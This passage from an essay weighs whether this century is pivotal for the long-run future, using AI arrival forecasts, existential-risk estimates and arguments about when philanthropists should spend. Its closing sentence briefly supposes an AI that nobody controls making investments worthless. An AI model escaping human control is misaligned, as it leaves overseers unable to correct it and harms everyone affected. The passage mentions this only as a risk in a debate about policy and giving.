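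These are good reasons to doubt that the danger will pass, but even a small chance that it will restores most of the value. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online critique of Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. If someone gives the best case in the table a 10 per cent chance and otherwise expects constant danger, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries. The value falls to one century only if the chance of the best case is about 0.6 per cent.

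Thorstad also leaves out, as too complicated for the paper, the argument that advanced AI could end the perils by putting one authority in charge of controlling every other risk. Karnofsky's stronger sense of importance depends on something like this, and so does the effect of arrival dates. If AI is both a large part of the danger and a possible end to it, a later arrival postpones both. Somebody who expects it in 2150 should move AI's share of Ord's one-in-six risk into the next century, and should expect people to face engineered diseases and nuclear weapons for longer without whatever protection AI might bring. If those other dangers carry a 10 per cent risk per century, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving one century of them and a 73 per cent chance of surviving three.

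### Slow medians and the year 2100

The table lists some of the later forecasts of advanced AI. One of them, a 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, gives the latest date among the older medians collected in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The forecasts define advanced AI differently, so their order is only a rough guide to which expects it latest.

| Forecast | Median |
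|---|---|
| Grace's survey, December 2024: machines better at every task | 2042 |
| Erdil, 2025: full automation of remote work | 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026: AGI | 2050, if it arrives by 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2022: advanced AI | 2060 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018: roughly human-level AI | 2068 |
| Adamczewski's merger of Grace's two questions, 2023 data | 2073 |
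| Grace's survey, December 2024: every occupation | 2098 |
| Grace's survey, 2023: every occupation | 2116 |
| Grace's survey, 2022: every occupation | 2164 |

Only the forecasts for automating every occupation have had median dates after 2100, and in the latest round that median moved to the 2090s. This still leaves almost half the probability for later centuries, so people who give that question the most weight have a reason to doubt that this century will be pivotal. The other forecasts provide little support for that doubt.

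Later arrival dates are much better evidence against a pivotal decade than against a pivotal century. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give AGI about a 20 per cent chance by 2039 but 80 per cent by 2100. Anyone who shares their view can think that the next 75 years may decide everything, but should not plan as if the next ten probably will. Karnofsky made his case for the century's importance in 2021 with a median forecast of 2060, which now counts as very late.

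### Ways to deny that the century is pivotal

One way to doubt this century's importance is to expect transformative AI after 2100. In an email published on the economics blog Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), Karnofsky wrote that specific arguments for this were "reasonably close to nonexistent". He named Hanson as a partial exception, but Hanson expects computer copies of human brains to cause explosive growth instead. Karnofsky's remark was a little too dismissive, since Davidson's prior gave AGI only a 20 per cent chance by 2100. But Davidson deliberately ignored all evidence about the state of AI, and after the results of 2026, anyone who still ignores it needs a special argument for doing so.

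A second way to deny that this century is pivotal is to accept early dates but deny that any moment will be decisive. Narayanan and Kapoor take this position, and so does Jeffrey Ding, who studies how new technologies affect the balance of power between countries. In Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, Ding says of AGI, "It's always two years away from being two years away." He therefore expects the gains to come from gradual diffusion. But a century of gradual change can still be pivotal. The Industrial Revolution had no decisive day, yet it changed nearly everything that came after it. To deny that this century is pivotal, gradualists also have to think that later generations will be able to undo what this one does.

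People can also think that the future is too short or too small for anyone to influence it much. Size is the weaker reason, because by MacAskill's figures the Earth alone could be home to 10,000 trillion people. But if existential risk stays at one in six per century forever, people can expect only about five more centuries after this one. This century would then be important mainly because few others will follow, which is very different from what Karnofsky means.

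### Multiplying the two chances

A simple estimate of whether this century is pivotal, in Karnofsky's stronger sense, is

P(advanced AI arrives by 2100) × P(its arrival fixes the long-run future)

The table uses his 25 per cent for the second factor, and then 2 per cent. The fast forecaster is invented.

| Forecast | Arrival by 2100 | Pivotal century, at 25% | Pivotal century, at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
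| Fast forecaster | 99% | 25% | 2.0% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | 80% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | 67% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Davidson's prior, 2021 | 20% | 5% | 0.4% |

Using the expert panel's forecast instead of the fast forecaster's lowers the answer by a fifth, while reducing the other factor from 25 to 2 per cent divides the answer by more than twelve. The years of work on timelines have therefore gone into the less important factor, at least for this question. Nobody has comparable evidence about the other factor, and Karnofsky describes his 25 per cent as a rough indication.

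The two factors are not independent. If values take 50 years to become fixed after AI arrives, only arrivals by 2050 can fix them this century. The expert panel's probability then falls from 80 to 40 per cent, and the chance of a pivotal century from 20 to 10 per cent. Later arrival also leaves more time to write laws and test AI systems, which might make it less likely that one group's values prevail permanently, or more likely that good ones do.

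People also disagree about how low the product can go before it stops mattering. MacAskill thought even 0.1 per cent might justify spending a lot, but Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't sure the same conclusions would follow from so small a chance.

### Acting now or waiting

Karnofsky advises "vigilance", by which he means doing whatever is robustly good today and otherwise getting into a position to act well later, since many hasty actions could make things worse. If he is wrong about this century's importance, people who follow his advice will have prepared for something that comes later or not at all, although their skills and institutions would keep some of their value. If Thorstad is right, more of the money should go to problems such as poverty, though he accepts that some work against extinction is worth funding just to protect people alive now. Ding would have the United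 States concentrate on spreading AI through its economy instead of racing to AGI. If there is a decisive moment after all, a country that followed his advice could be behind.

Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, argues for waiting much longer. In *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), he points out that American shares have returned over 7 per cent a year for a century, which multiplies money about a thousandfold in a hundred years. Like MacAskill, he expects later donors to know more, and thinks a more pivotal moment than ours may come. He gives the example of land, where a hundred-year lease costs about 90 per cent of the price of owning it outright, so a buyer willing to wait a century can own it from then on for the other 10 per cent.

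The existence of other donors strengthens his case. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models two funders who support the same cause but care differently about the future. In the simplest version, the impatient funder pays for everything early, and the patient one spends nothing until later. In an online discussion of his case, he estimated that a patient funder who starts with as much money as the impatient one should wait about fifty years before spending. For a cause as broad as raising everyone's consumption, the wait might be a thousand years, though he adds that the fund would probably not last that long.

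How arrival dates affect this advice also depends on how fast a donor's money grows relative to the cost of doing good. Suppose she invests until 2100, and her money is useless if AGI arrives first, which the panel thinks 80 per cent likely. At 5 per cent a year her money grows 37-fold, so even with a one in five chance of being in time, waiting does about seven times as much expected good as giving now. But if the cost of doing good rises with the economy, and her return is only one point above economic growth, the effective value of her money only doubles, and waiting does less than half as much expected good as giving now. War, confiscation or trustees who abandon her aims would further reduce the value of waiting.

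People with very short timelines can favour saving too. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Davidson suggest that large donors who invest in AI might multiply their money 10 to 100 times, then spend most of it during the intelligence explosion, when AI workers could do much of the work that charities now struggle to hire people for. They think the case is much weaker for small donors. Carol N (2026) reports in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that a draft by MacAskill suggests a large donor might give away 5 per cent of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N prefers 30 to 50 per cent.

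Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* estimates that OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's donors may have $400 billion to give at current valuations. If all of it followed MacAskill's draft, charities would receive $20 billion by the end of 2029, compared with $120 to $200 billion on the other view. Carol N argues in a reply on Manifund that people should spend while they still have some power over what happens, and that grants made now create better things to fund within a few years. If Carol N is wrong, donors will have given up very large returns and paid people for work that AI could soon do much better. If MacAskill is wrong, the money may still be in AI shares when those shares crash, or when an AI that nobody controls has made it worthless.
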